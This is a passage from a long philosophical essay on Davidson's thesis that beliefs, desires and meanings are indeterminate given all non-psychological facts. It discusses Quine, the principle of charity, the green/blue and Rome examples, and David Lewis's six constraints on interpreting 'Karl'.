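# Davidson on whether the non-psychological facts fix what anyone believes and desires

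## The claim and the terms it uses

Donald Davidson (1917–2003) was an American philosopher of action, mind and language. Much of his work concerns how anyone can find out what another person believes, wants and means. Part of his answer is that two accounts of a person's beliefs and desires can differ and both be correct, even if both fit all the facts about that person's movements, brain and surroundings. The idea grew out of the work of his teacher W. V. O. Quine, who argued in 1960 that there is no single correct way to translate one language into another. Philosophers have disputed both men's versions ever since.

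A woman picks up an umbrella on her way out. The obvious explanation is that she wants to stay dry and believes the umbrella will keep the rain off. McGinn uses the same case in *Belief, Desire, and Action* to show that each half of the explanation needs the other. The desire will not lead her to take an umbrella unless she believes that umbrellas keep people dry, nor will the belief unless she wants to stay dry. But the movement of her arm also fits other pairs of belief and desire. She may want to return the umbrella to a colleague and believe that she will see him at work. She may expect strong sun and want shade. She may even want to get wet and hold the odd belief that umbrellas let the rain through. Her arm can move the same way in each case because a change in the desire can make up for a change in the belief.

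More observation narrows the range of possible explanations. If she opens the umbrella at the first drops, the story about the colleague becomes less plausible. But each new observation is evidence about one attitude only given assumptions about others, since she opens it at the first drops only if she notices them and does not mind wearing the umbrella out. In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson made the point general, arguing that beliefs and desires lead to behaviour only through further beliefs, desires and acts of attention, without limit. In his example, someone could try to define a man's belief that there is life on Mars as a readiness to produce the sound "Yes" on hearing the sound "Is there life on Mars?" The definition works only if the man understands English, makes the sound on purpose and makes it in answer to the question, and every repair adds another psychological condition.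 Asking the woman why she took the umbrella meets the same difficulty, because her answer is evidence only for a listener who already knows what she means by her words.

In practice, nobody doubts for long why someone took an umbrella, because further observation soon rules out the more far-fetched pairs of belief and desire. Davidson's claim is about which pairs remain possible when observation is complete.

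### The thesis

The states at issue are propositional attitudes, mental states with a content that a sentence can give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives as examples the belief that the earth moves and the hope that it will rain. Davidson picked out these states by a grammatical feature of the sentences that report them. In most sentences, replacing one name for a thing with another doesn't turn a truth into a falsehood, but after verbs like "believes" it seems that it can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* uses the example of Galileo, who said that the earth moves. The earth is also the planet on which Davidson was born in 1917, but Galileo certainly never said or believed that the planet on which Davidson was born in 1917 moves.

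Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people's behaviour by attitudes such as belief and desire. Someone who knows that Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard she will be at the party can predict that he will take steps to avoid her.

Non-psychological facts are facts stated without any word for a belief, desire, meaning or other attitude. They include the fact that the woman's fingers closed round a handle, the state of the sky and the firing of her neurons. They don't include the fact that she reached for the umbrella, because reaching is something people do on purpose. Davidson wanted to consider as many non-psychological facts as possible, so in "The Material Mind" (1973, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001) he supposed that physics could describe every detail of a man's brain and nervous system. He concluded that this knowledge would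 provide no shortcut to interpreting the man.

The last part of the claim to explain is what one may call the basic commitments of psychology, the principles an interpreter must assume to attribute attitudes at all. The chief ones are that the subject is largely rational and largely right about its surroundings. In *Mental Events*, Davidson explained the status of these principles by comparing them with a rule about length. If one rod could be longer than a second, and the second longer than a third, while the first was not longer than the third, nobody could assign lengths to rods consistently. The rule that excludes this is partly constitutive of what length is, and we don't establish it by measuring rods. Davidson gave rationality a similar role in psychology. An observer who finds no coherent pattern at all in a creature's behavior has not discovered a thoroughly confused believer, because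 a creature must be coherent to some degree to have beliefs about anything.

An interpretation is a complete assignment of beliefs, desires and, for speakers, meanings to a subject. The thesis is that more than one interpretation of a subject is correct, even given every non-psychological fact about the subject and the basic commitments of psychology. That is, at least two interpretations assign the subject different attitudes, the facts and commitments together exclude neither, and nothing else excludes either. The condition that nothing else excludes either is the most important part of the thesis. It depends on the exhaustion claim, according to which the evidence open to an interpreter contains everything that makes an interpretation correct.

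Davidson stated the thesis more strongly in some papers than in others. In "Mental Events" he wrote that there "may be no objective grounds for choice" between the acceptable theories. In "The Material Mind" he made the stronger claim that belief and meaning "cannot be uniquely reconstructed from speech behaviour". Piers Rawling (2003), in "Radical Interpretation", takes him to hold that a great many interpretations are true of any agent. The thesis as stated needs only two, and it leaves open how much they differ. It would be true even if they disagreed only about whether someone thinks a certain scarf is red or reddish orange, a disagreement few people would find troubling.

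### Radical interpretation, charity and supervenience

Davidson's test case is radical interpretation, the task of working out a subject's beliefs, desires and meanings with no prior knowledge of any of them. Rawling pictures two castaways on an island, one of whom cannot tell at first whether the other has a language. Davidson wanted to know what knowledge would be enough to understand a speaker, and what evidence could support that knowledge. He did not suppose that people usually interpret each other this way, or that they carry a theory of interpretation in their heads.

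The castaway soon faces a problem with two unknowns. Whether a speaker accepts a sentence as true depends on both what it means in her language and what she believes about the world, but an observer sees only whether she accepts it. The principle of charity is the rule that a speaker be interpreted as largely consistent and as holding largely true beliefs. It lets the interpreter hold her beliefs roughly fixed while he works out what her words mean. He assumes that she mostly reasons logically (coherence) and that she mostly believes what he would believe in her place, especially about things in plain view (correspondence). If she accepts "Es regnet" when rain is falling around her, he takes her to believe that it is raining and makes a first guess at what the words mean.

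The name "principle of charity" goes back to a 1959 paper by Neil Wilson. Rawling calls it a misnomer because it suggests kindness, whereas an interpreter who drops the principle is no longer interpreting. The principle also lets an interpreter attribute false beliefs. If an interpreter knows that a speaker has been away for a month, it may be better to credit her with an outdated belief than to suppose that she uses words in an unusual way.

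Davidson also held that the mental supervenes on the physical, so two things cannot differ mentally without differing physically. This is consistent with the thesis that the physical facts do not settle the mental ones, because supervenience only compares subjects. If two women are exact physical duplicates in exactly similar worlds, every interpretation that fits one fits the other, but more than one interpretation may fit both. The comparison has to include more than what is inside the subject's body. Davidson's example is a man who goes to the opera to keep a promise. He keeps it on one evening but fails to on another because he has forgotten the right date, though his intention, his beliefs and everything physical inside him might be the same both times. The physical difference lies in what happened earlier.

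### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Evidence underdetermines a theory when it fits more than one. A footprint in a flower bed may fit two suspects who wear the same boots, but only one of them stood there, whether or not anybody ever learns which. Indeterminacy is a stronger condition, because it requires that no further fact makes one of the fitting theories uniquely correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives an example from Davidson in which a speaker often applies "blue" to things that most people call green, such as emeralds. An interpreter may decide that by "blue" she means green and believes, truly, that emeralds are green, or that she means blue and believes, falsely, that emeralds are blue. Davidson held that nothing in the world makes one of these choices right, provided that the interpreter sticks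 to his choice and adjusts the rest of his account to match. A few questions about the colour of the sky might well seem to favour one reading, so the case illustrates indeterminacy only if both accounts would still fit the evidence equally well however long the questioning went on.

The usual term in the literature is "indeterminacy of interpretation". "Intentional indeterminism" is a label for the part of it that concerns belief and desire. "Intentional" here means being about something, as a belief can be about rain. The label has nothing to do with free will or with indeterminism in physics, the view that earlier events do not fix later ones. In "The Material Mind", Davidson explicitly supposed that quantum effects make no difference to predicting a man's movements, and it remained just as hard to determine what the man believes.

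Davidson also treated the "anomalism of the mental" as a separate claim. This is his view that no strict laws allow anyone to predict or explain mental events. He traced it partly to indeterminacy, but he denied that having several equally good interpretations was enough to produce it, since a scientist could pick one arbitrarily and look for laws relative to that choice.

### From Quine's translator to Davidson's interpreter

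Davidson's claim derives from an idea that Quine set out in *Word and Object* (1960) through a thought experiment he called radical translation. A linguist meets a speaker whose language is wholly unknown to her. A rabbit runs past, the speaker utters "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess. She tests it by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting whether he assents or dissents, which is the only kind of evidence Quine allowed her. If he assents whenever a rabbit is in view, a second linguist who wrote down "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" will find exactly the same support, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. The first linguist can't settle the matter by pointing to an ear, then to a foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The expression she translates as "is the same as" might equally mean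 "is part of the same rabbit as", and then his "yes" fits both translations. Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which is right. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor later tried to sharpen the objection that questions about sameness could decide between the translations, while Christopher Hookway defended Quine on the ground that a sufficiently strange translation can always accommodate the answers.

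Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that the indeterminacy of translation is just ordinary underdetermination. Physical theories also go beyond their evidence, and nobody infers that there is no fact about tables and trees. Quine's reply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, is that translation remains undetermined even after a theory of nature is settled. Suppose that two linguists accept the same theory of nature. Each must still decide which theory to attribute to the speaker. One may attribute the theory they share, and the other an odd rival that agrees with it on everything observable. Nothing in their shared theory favours either attribution. The reply depends on Quine's physicalism, the premise that where the physical facts do not fix an answer, there is no answer. A reader who rejects that premise can accept the rest of the argument and still hold, with Chomsky,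 that one translation is correct.

Davidson took over Quine's method but changed its aim. Quine's linguist compiles a manual that pairs sentences of one language with sentences of another, and its reader could in principle understand neither language. Davidson's interpreter has to say under what conditions the speaker's sentences are true, and has to work out her beliefs and desires at the same time. Davidson also allows the interpreter to know, before understanding a word, which sentences the speaker holds true. Holding a sentence true is itself an attitude, so a thesis about non-psychological facts has to start from more basic facts. Rawling therefore starts from bodily movements and their circumstances, described without psychological terms.

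Davidson's other large change to Quine's account was to start interpretation from the objects and events that speaker and interpreter can both observe. Quine had started from stimulation, the activation of a speaker's sensory receptors. Davidson imagined a man whose receptors respond to a passing warthog exactly as other people's respond to a rabbit, and who says "Gavagai!" when he sees one. If we interpret him by his stimulation, he means "rabbit" and is wrong, but if we interpret him by the object, he means "warthog" and is right. Davidson preferred the second reading, which is one reason he thought most of anyone's plainest beliefs must be true. Quine moved part of the way towards Davidson's view but still located stimulation at the nerve endings.

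According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson's revised method leaves somewhat less indeterminacy than Quine's, partly because the interpreter must find the structure of elementary logic in the speaker's language. Davidson also rejected Quine's conclusion that there are no facts about meaning. The remaining indeterminacy is not merely a limit on what interpreters can know, according to the Stanford article, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it only an epistemological problem. In both accounts, Davidson gave up the idea that only one interpretation is correct but still held that meaning and belief are real, a combination his critics have found hard to accept.

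### The main answers

Davidson holds that several interpretations are correct. In a 1974 paper also called "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis asked how the physical facts about a person determine the person's attitudes, and held that they leave little open. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that Davidson starts from behavioural facts and Lewis from physical facts, and that programmes like Lewis's have gradually replaced behavioural ones. This contrast fits Davidson's method better than his thesis, because "The Material Mind" extends the thesis to a complete physics of the brain.

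Other philosophers reply that Davidson's interpreter ignores the facts that settle what a person believes and desires. Some point to the mechanisms inside the head that produce a person's behaviour. Others point to what people know about their own minds. The woman with the umbrella, for example, can apparently tell why she took it without observing her own behaviour.

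## Davidson's argument that rival interpretations fit all the facts

Davidson developed his argument over more than twenty years, mainly in four papers. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973) he asked what an interpreter has to find out and from what evidence, and in "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974) he asked how belief and meaning depend on each other. He turned to what single words refer to in "The Inscrutability of Reference" (1979). In "Indeterminism and Antirealism" (1997) he said which kinds of indeterminacy he thought remained.

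Davidson first tries to show that more than one interpretation fits everything an interpreter could observe. That alone would be ordinary underdetermination, as when a footprint fits two suspects. He also needs the exhaustion claim, which rules out any further fact that could make one of the interpretations uniquely correct.

### The theory an interpreter needs

People understand sentences they have never met before, and there is no limit to how many. An interpreter therefore needs a finite theory from which he can work out the truth condition of any sentence, meaning the circumstances in which it would be true. Davidson took the form of this theory from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to define truth for formal languages. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, illustrates it with a tiny language that has one name, "Asa", one predicate, "runs", and the words "not" and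 "and". Four axioms cover the whole language:

1. "Asa" refers to Asa.
2. A name followed by "runs" is a true sentence if and only if the thing the name refers to runs.
3. A sentence with "not" in front of it is true if and only if the sentence without "not" is not true.
4. Two sentences joined by "and" are true together if and only if each is true.

Axioms 1 and 2 together imply that "Asa runs" is true if and only if Asa runs. Philosophers call a result of this form a T-sentence. Anyone who knows the four axioms can derive a T-sentence for each of the infinitely many sentences of the language.

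With a single name, an interpreter could do without reference and learn the T-sentence for "Asa runs". But ten names and ten predicates make a hundred simple sentences. Counting the axioms for "not" and "and", an interpreter would need 102 axioms to learn these sentences one at a time, but only 22 to learn the names and predicates separately. Davidson thought that reference was only a device for getting the truth conditions of whole sentences right, and this view underlies his example about Rome.

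Tarski defined truth by assuming that we already know which sentences translate which. Davidson could not assume this, because a radical interpreter does not yet know any translations, so in 1973 he required only that the T-sentences be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Davidson's philosophy of language explains why this looks too weak. Since snow is white and grass is green, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, yet the German sentence has nothing to do with grass. Davidson answered that an interpreter has to get a whole theory right. A theory that pairs "Schnee" with grass will fail when speakers point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee". T-sentences must also hold as laws, so they have to give the right result even in circumstances that never arise. Davidson's claim is about the rival interpretations that pass these tests, and many apparent rivals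 fail them.

### From sentences held true to beliefs and meanings

The interpreter's evidence is which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. He can often tell that someone holds a sentence true without knowing what it means, as a visitor to a foreign church can tell that the congregation accepts the creed it recites. He starts from single cases, such as a speaker holding "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday while it is raining near her. From many such cases he generalises that she holds the sentence true when and only when it is raining near her. He takes this as support for the T-sentence that "Es regnet", spoken by her at a given time, is true if and only if it is raining near her at that time.

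In drawing this last conclusion, he infers what is true from what she accepts, and observation alone does not justify that inference. If she regularly mistook the spray from a fountain for rain, she would hold the sentence true on those occasions too, though her words would mean the same. In 1974 Davidson called holding a sentence true the "vector of two forces", the speaker's beliefs and the meanings of her words. Similarly, a boat's drift results from both wind and current, so someone who measures only the drift can attribute it to a strong wind and a weak current, or to the reverse.

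The principle of charity lets the interpreter start by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about the weather around her. Once he has worked out what many of her sentences mean, he can go back and identify the occasions when she was wrong.

Charity narrows the choice of interpretations in several ways, and the assumption that the speaker is consistent helps most at the start. If she regularly accepts a sentence when she rejects the same sentence with an added syllable, and vice versa, the syllable probably means "not". Quine also identified "not" and "and" from patterns of assent and dissent. Davidson extended this method to the words for "all" and "some" and the pronouns that refer back to them, so he did not share Quine's view that the inner structure of the simplest sentences is indeterminate.

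Sentences about things out of view are harder to interpret, but Davidson thought an interpreter could often do better with them than Quine believed. The interpreter can find out how strongly a speaker takes one sentence to support another. Suppose the speaker becomes more willing to accept a sentence the interpreter does not understand whenever she accepts that dark clouds are gathering, and less willing when she accepts that the sky is clearing. That sentence may well be about coming rain, even if no rain is falling when she says it.

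In "Mental Events", Davidson wrote that an interpreter looks for a theory on which the speaker is consistent, believes truths and loves what is good, all by the interpreter's own lights. He thought that, people being what they are, no simple theory will fully meet these demands. Many theories will strike a more or less acceptable compromise, and between these "there may be no objective grounds for choice". For example, one theory might credit a speaker with an extra true belief but also an odd desire, while another credits the speaker with an ordinary desire but also a mistake. The principle of charity does not include a rule for weighing the odd desire against the mistake.

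An interpreter also tests his theory as a whole, so if he changes his reading of one sentence, he can still fit the evidence by changing his readings of others. If a speaker accepts a sentence that two interpreters would both reject, one can attribute a false belief to her and the other an unusual meaning to her words.

### The speaker who calls emeralds "blue"

An interpreter can give two accounts of the speaker who calls emeralds "blue". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on indeterminacy explains the four points on which they differ.

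| | He explains the difference by her words | He explains the difference by her beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| What she means by "blue" | green | blue |
| What she believes about the emerald | that it is green | that it is blue |
| Whether her belief is true | yes | no |
| Whether "That emerald is blue", as she uses it, is true | yes | no |

Both columns fit the fact that she accepts the sentence in front of emeralds, but each account also has consequences for what she says about other things. Suppose that she calls grass "green" and the sky "blue". If she simply meant green by "blue", she would be saying that the sky is green, and she would make many similar mistakes. An interpreter who wants her to be right about emeralds must say that her "blue" covers everything other people call blue and also the particular green of emeralds. An interpreter who gives the word its usual meaning must explain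 why she is wrong about emeralds but not about grass, perhaps because she misjudges shades near the border between blue and green. Both accounts are possible, but they make the example more convincing for colours near a border than for plain green.

Davidson's own example, in the 1997 paper, is about the border between green and blue. He found that he very often disagreed with other people over whether an object was green or blue. The disagreement was consistent, since he called a fairly definite range of things green that they called blue. He might have been wrong about the colour of these things, or he might not have used the two words quite as others did. Some of his statements about colours are false on the first account and true on the second. He thought an interpreter could accommodate either account by adjusting the interpretation of his other sentences and beliefs, so there might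 be no way to decide between them.

Suppose, for example, that a friend tells him that everybody else calls a certain teal scarf blue, and he replies that everybody else is wrong. An interpreter who thinks he misjudges the scarf can count the reply as another of his mistakes. An interpreter who thinks his word "green" has a wider range than usual will say that he is right about the scarf. But this interpreter must now say that he is wrong about other people, since they spoke truly in their own sense of "blue". The error has moved from his belief about the scarf to his belief about what others have said, and it is no longer obvious which account makes him right more often. If he said instead that he knew he used "green" more widely than most people, that would count strongly for a difference in meaning. The case stays indeterminate only if he would never say or do anything of that kind.

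Davidson traced this kind of indeterminacy to Quine's attack on the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences. An analytic sentence, such as "Bachelors are unmarried", is supposed to be true because of what its words mean, while the truth of a synthetic sentence, such as "It's raining", also depends on how the world is. If the distinction were sharp, an interpreter could pick out the sentences about green that are true by meaning alone and check whether Davidson accepted the same ones as everyone else. If he did, the quarrel over the scarf would be about its colour; otherwise it would be about the meaning of "green". Quine argued that nobody can draw the distinction in a principled way, and Davidson agreed. Without it, an interpreter has no general test for telling a disagreement about facts from a difference in meaning.

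### The speaker who talks about Rome

Davidson's other example leaves the truth of every sentence as it was. On the ordinary interpretation, a speaker's word "Rome" refers to Rome, and her predicate "is a city in Italy" is true of cities in Italy. On a shifted interpretation, "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and the predicate is true of the areas that lie 100 miles south of cities in Italy. The two interpretations yield different truth conditions for the sentence "Rome is a city in Italy":

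- Ordinary: it is true if and only if Rome is a city in Italy.
- Shifted: it is true if and only if the area 100 miles south of Rome lies 100 miles south of some city in Italy.

The two conditions hold in exactly the same circumstances. An interpreter's evidence is about when a speaker accepts whole sentences, so evidence that supports one interpretation also supports the other.

Davidson insisted that an interpreter shift reference everywhere or not at all, because one who moved the reference of "Rome" but left the predicate alone would make the sentence true only if a stretch of the Tyrrhenian Sea were a city in Italy. Keeping to one method throughout also answers some natural objections. One is that the speaker will deny that Rome is the area 100 miles south of Rome. On the shifted interpretation, "the area 100 miles south of Rome" refers to an area 200 miles south of the city, so the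 two expressions still refer to different places and her denial is still true. Another is that she might stand in the Colosseum and say "This is Rome", but the interpreter can shift the reference of "this" by the same distance.

Williams gives a general recipe that does not depend on the geography. It starts from any interpretation on which each name *N* refers to an object *n*. It then uses a rule *f* that assigns every object a partner, so that no two objects share a partner and every object is the partner of something. On the new interpretation, *N* refers to *f(n)*, the partner of *n*. If a predicate was true of the things that are *F* on the old interpretation, it is true of exactly the partners of those things on the new one. A sentence that applies the predicate to *N* is then true if and only if *f(n)* is the partner of something that is *F*. Since no two objects share a partner,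 that thing can only be *n*. The sentence is therefore true if and only if *n* is *F*, as it was on the old interpretation.

The rule can be as strange as one likes. It might swap Aristotle with a small furry creature on Alpha Centauri and leave everything else alone, and "Aristotle" would then refer to the creature. Williams, in *Permutations and Foster Problems*, reports the conclusion of Davidson's 1979 paper through the example of an interpreter who has no grounds for taking "Londres" to refer to London rather than Sydney.

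Most people will feel that one of these interpretations is plainly right. Davidson attributed this feeling mainly to convenience. We translate word for word where we can, and we use the shortest method available, but he did not think this made the longer methods wrong. Someone might object that "Rome" does not mean an area 100 miles south of Rome. Davidson answered that individual words do not have meanings but have a role in fixing the truth conditions of sentences, and that both interpretations capture this role equally well.

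The thesis that attributions of belief are indeterminate needs examples like the one about colour, in which the rival interpreters credit the speaker with different beliefs, one true and one false. In the Rome example, only the reference of words changes. Davidson accepted that we then cannot tell which object a person is thinking about, but he held that the different ways of representing her thoughts mark no difference in their content. Somebody who believes that each person has exactly one correct set of beliefs could therefore accept everything he said about Rome.

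The Rome argument is also open to doubt. *The Price of Inscrutability* divides arguments of this type into two premises. One is that many assignments of reference give the right results for whole sentences, a technical claim open to proof. The other, more controversial premise is that what fixes interpretation operates at the level of whole sentences. Davidson accepted it because he thought only sentences have a use in communication. In *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle*, Jackman questions Davidson's assumption that a theory with its references reshuffled is always as satisfactory as the original. He points out that interpreters use theories of truth as parts of larger theories of behaviour, rather than reading them directly off the world. If a woman boards a train to Rome, for instance, the fact that she was thinking about Rome and not about a patch of sea seems relevant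 to explaining why.

In the paper on permutations, Williams argues that the principle needed to make the argument work for Davidson's kind of theory also brings back the problem about snow and grass. Roughly, to get from the shifted axioms to the plain condition that Rome is a city in Italy, an interpreter has to add a further truth about how the shift pairs places. If interpreters may add truths freely, they may also add that snow is white if and only if grass is green, which allows the absurd reading of "Schnee ist weiss" again. These objections concern reference and do not affect the colour example.

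### The exhaustion claim

Even if both accounts of the colour words fit all the evidence, a critic who sides with Chomsky can still say that one of them is correct and that we have no way to find out which. Davidson needs the exhaustion claim to rule this out. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, explains that, on this claim, the evidence available to a radical interpreter, given the constraints on interpretation, determines all the facts about meaning and makes them knowable. If that is right, two theories that all the evidence supports equally well also capture the facts equally well.

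The argument also needs the exhaustion claim to get from the interpreter's evidence to the non-psychological facts as a whole. An interpreter observes what people say and do in their surroundings but does not examine their brains. Facts about the brain could add to his evidence only if they bore on meaning in a way that never showed in anything the speaker would say or do. According to the exhaustion claim, they do not. Philosophers are therefore disputing this claim when they argue that brain science or a person's own knowledge of her mind can settle which interpretation is correct.

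Davidson's main reason for the claim was that meaning is "essentially public". People learn a language by observing what others say about things they can both see, and they later understand one another in the same way. If a difference in meaning made no difference to anything a speaker would say or do, no child could learn it and no listener could detect it, so it would play no part in communication. In "Belief and the Basis of Meaning", Davidson described our everyday concepts of language and meaning as part of an intuitive theory that organises more basic data, and he warned against treating them "as if they had a life of their own". He took a similar view of beliefs, which, as *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* notes, he called "constructs" used to make sense of behaviour.

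By 1997 Davidson had tied this point to the possibility of thought itself. He argued that a creature has a basis for the idea of being wrong, and therefore of being right, only when it and another creature respond to the same things in the world and to each other's responses. If this is correct, a thought whose content had no connection with any such exchange would not be about anything.

These considerations make a strong case that meaning cannot be wholly private, but the exhaustion claim is a stronger thesis. People may learn meanings from public evidence even if that evidence is not all that fixes what they learn. In another essay of the same period, Davidson described a learner who points at a bird and hears that it is a cormorant. One such exchange fits many possible meanings, but he remarked that learners often get the word right at the first try because they share their teachers'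 habits of generalisation. A critic could say that these habits are a further fact about the learner, and that they determine the meaning when the evidence leaves it open. Davidson could reply that shared habits affect how people go on to use the word, and so are part of the public evidence. This reply works for any difference in habit that would sooner or later show in use, but the dispute is about whether every difference that matters would do so.

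Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, who published a long critical study of Davidson in 2005, could not reconstruct a persuasive argument for the exhaustion claim from his writings. According to Gross, they held that underdetermination would become indeterminacy if the concepts in question were purely theoretical, with no content beyond their use in organising the evidence. The concept of the average family is a plausible example, since there are no facts about the average family beyond the facts about families. Lepore and Ludwig thought that Davidson wrongly treated belief and meaning as concepts of this kind, partly because people know their own beliefs without consulting evidence about their behaviour. They allowed, however, that on questions this basic there may be no wholly persuasive argument that doesn't beg the question. The choice may then depend on which position fits best with everything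 else we believe. If so, the exhaustion claim is best treated as a proposal about what belief and meaning are, and its consequences count as evidence for or against it.

### How much indeterminacy remains

Some indeterminacy is trivial, since one person can often report the same thought in several different sentences. Quine meant cases where the sentences are not even roughly synonymous, and Davidson wrote in 1997 that he accepted most of these. He named two important kinds on which he and Quine still agreed. One comes from the inscrutability of reference, as in the Rome example, and the other from the lack of a clear line between analytic and synthetic sentences, as in the colour example.

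This is a more definite answer than he had given in 1970, when he wrote only of "many theories" that might be equally acceptable. The two papers do not establish that he came to think less was indeterminate. In 1970 he was describing how interpreters balance consistency, true belief and sensible desires, and he did not say how much the acceptable theories could differ. In 1997 he was sorting indeterminacy by its source, and he did not present the result as a change of mind. He held in 1997 that no evidence could show one way of connecting words with things to be the right one. About the colour words he said only that there "may be" no way to decide, which is as cautious as his wording in 1970.

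The difference is clearer in how he described the rivals. By 1997 he was comparing them to different scales for measuring temperature, and he denied that they were incompatible. He also resisted the stronger view of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that two systems of belief attribution might differ enough to predict different behaviour without anything to establish which gave the person's real beliefs. Davidson replied that Dennett had given no reason to deny that there are objective grounds for choosing between conflicting hypotheses about what someone believes. He did not regard the temperature comparison as a concession, but it makes the colour example harder to reconcile with his view, because the two accounts in that example disagree about whether some of a man's statements are true.

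Neither of the two kinds he listed obviously covers the woman with the umbrella. In her case, a change in the belief attributed to her can be offset by a change in the desire, and the meanings of her words need not be involved. Davidson extended the interpreter's evidence to include which sentences a speaker would prefer to be true, and he used decision theory to connect these preferences with beliefs and desires. Whether different pairs of belief and desire could still fit that further evidence is a separate question from whether "green" and "Rome" have more than one correct interpretation.

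## Lewis's case that the physical facts leave little open

The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) agreed with Davidson that people have the attitudes that the best interpretation assigns to them, and that an interpreter has to treat people as largely rational. But he thought that Davidson used only some of the constraints that a correct interpretation must meet, and that the full set would leave only mild indeterminacy.

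### The problem of Karl

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows everything physical about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind. She knows how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and the mass and charge of every particle in his body. She also knows his physical history and how he would have moved if other things had happened to him. She has to work out from these facts what he believes and desires, both as she would put it in her language and as he would put it in his, and under what conditions his sentences are true.

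Lewis did not mind that nobody could do this in practice, because he used the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise a different question, "how do the facts determine these facts?" He assumed that the mental supervenes on the physical, and that if the physical facts don't settle what Karl believes, nothing else does. Davidson could accept both assumptions, since neither implies anything about how often the physical facts leave Karl's beliefs unsettled.

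To get from physics to psychology, the interpreter needs principles, and Lewis took these from common sense. He thought everyone shares a theory of persons, consisting of platitudes about how beliefs, desires and meanings normally relate to one another, to what people perceive and to what they do. These platitudes define the concepts of belief, desire and meaning, so something counts as Karl's system of beliefs and desires only if it more or less conforms to them. Lewis kept scientific discoveries out of the theory because an interpreter who relied on them would no longer be talking about belief and desire in the ordinary sense. His platitudes have the same role as the basic commitments of psychology in Davidson's thesis. The more platitudes there are, the fewer interpretations will satisfy them all.

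### The six constraints

Lewis listed six constraints and allowed that he might have overlooked others. Two of them concern Karl's beliefs and desires directly.

The principle of charity requires Karl to believe and desire what he ought to. Lewis quoted Davidson's version, in which the interpreter looks for a consistent believer of truths, but he preferred one that made more allowance for Karl's history. If Karl has lived among misleading evidence, he should have the false beliefs that anyone would have formed in his place. In Lewis's improved version, a single method of learning from experience must roughly yield both our beliefs from our evidence and Karl's beliefs from his. A single set of basic values must also roughly yield both our desires, given our beliefs, and Karl's desires, given his. The match is only rough because training affects people in different ways, and Karl may, for example,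 have learned to like raw eel.

The rationalization principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for the way his body moves. Lewis spelled this out with decision theory, which ranks an agent's options by expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values the agent places on its possible outcomes, each multiplied by how probable the agent thinks that outcome is. The movement Karl makes at a given moment should have the highest expected utility of all those open to him, or tie for it. The interpreter has to start from raw movements. She may use the fact that Karl's fingers followed a certain path, but not that he signed a cheque, because signing already involves an intention.

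Two more constraints concern language. Lewis wrote Karl's sentences in Pig Latin, and one of them is "Ionlay!", which is true if a lion is present. By the principle of truthfulness, Karl should want not to utter it unless a lion is present, and should believe that a lion is present when he hears someone else utter it. He should also believe that the people he talks to have the same wish and respond in the same way. The principle of generativity requires the interpreter to derive the truth conditions of all Karl's sentences from a finite and reasonably simple set of rules. A theory in Tarski's style would meet this requirement.

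The remaining two principles connect what Karl thinks with how he would express it. According to the manifestation principle, the sentences Karl could be brought to utter should normally express things he believes, unless he has reason to lie or keep a secret. The triangle principle requires his beliefs to stay the same whichever language someone reports them in. If "Ionlay!" has the same truth condition as the interpreter's sentence "A lion is here", he must believe what one expresses exactly as strongly as what the other expresses.

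### Attitudes first, meanings second

Lewis reconstructed Davidson's method as an attempt to find beliefs and meanings together, starting from the sentences Karl holds true and using only charity, generativity and the triangle principle. He objected that the method made no use of the principle of truthfulness and did not require that the beliefs it assigned make sense of what Karl does when he isn't talking. He therefore thought Davidson's problem might be "severely indeterminate if taken by itself", even if the whole problem of Karl had a fairly definite solution.

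Lewis preferred to begin with all of Karl's behaviour and everything Karl has perceived, and to settle Karl's beliefs and desires by the principles of charity and rationalization. At this stage the interpreter treats Karl's speech as just more movement to be explained. She then uses his attitudes about speaking, such as his wish not to utter "Ionlay!" unless a lion is present, to assign meanings to his sentences. Finally, she uses the triangle principle to work out how Karl would express his own beliefs.

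If a stranger looks up at the first drops of rain, opens her umbrella and hurries to take in her washing, an interpreter who follows Lewis can conclude that she believes it is raining before he understands a word she says. If she then says "Es regnet", he already knows the belief and only has to work out what the sentence means. Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what she believes and what the sentence means, and Lewis's interpreter identifies the belief without relying on the meaning.

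This works well for rain and lions, but some beliefs seem impossible to have without a language. In *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, Pautz reviews a recent book that follows Lewis's order. His example is the belief that a heap contains exactly 6,483,074 grains of sand. He argues that nothing a person without language could do or perceive would give her that belief. Lewis's interpreter can treat the sounds Karl makes as behaviour, and counting aloud may be the behaviour that supports such a belief. But Pautz asks why mere sounds should be essential to any belief if beliefs come before meanings.

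Lewis's main claim is about how many complete interpretations satisfy all six constraints. He called the order of steps a side issue, because an all-knowing interpreter could try out every interpretation and keep the ones that satisfy them all.

### What Lewis conceded

Lewis expected her to keep more than one. He thought it hopeless to deny that the truth conditions of whole sentences leave the meanings of their parts open. In 1975, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that we should distrust any method that is supposed to settle whether "gavagai" is true of rabbits or of brief stages of rabbits. So at that point he could have accepted what Davidson later said about "Rome".

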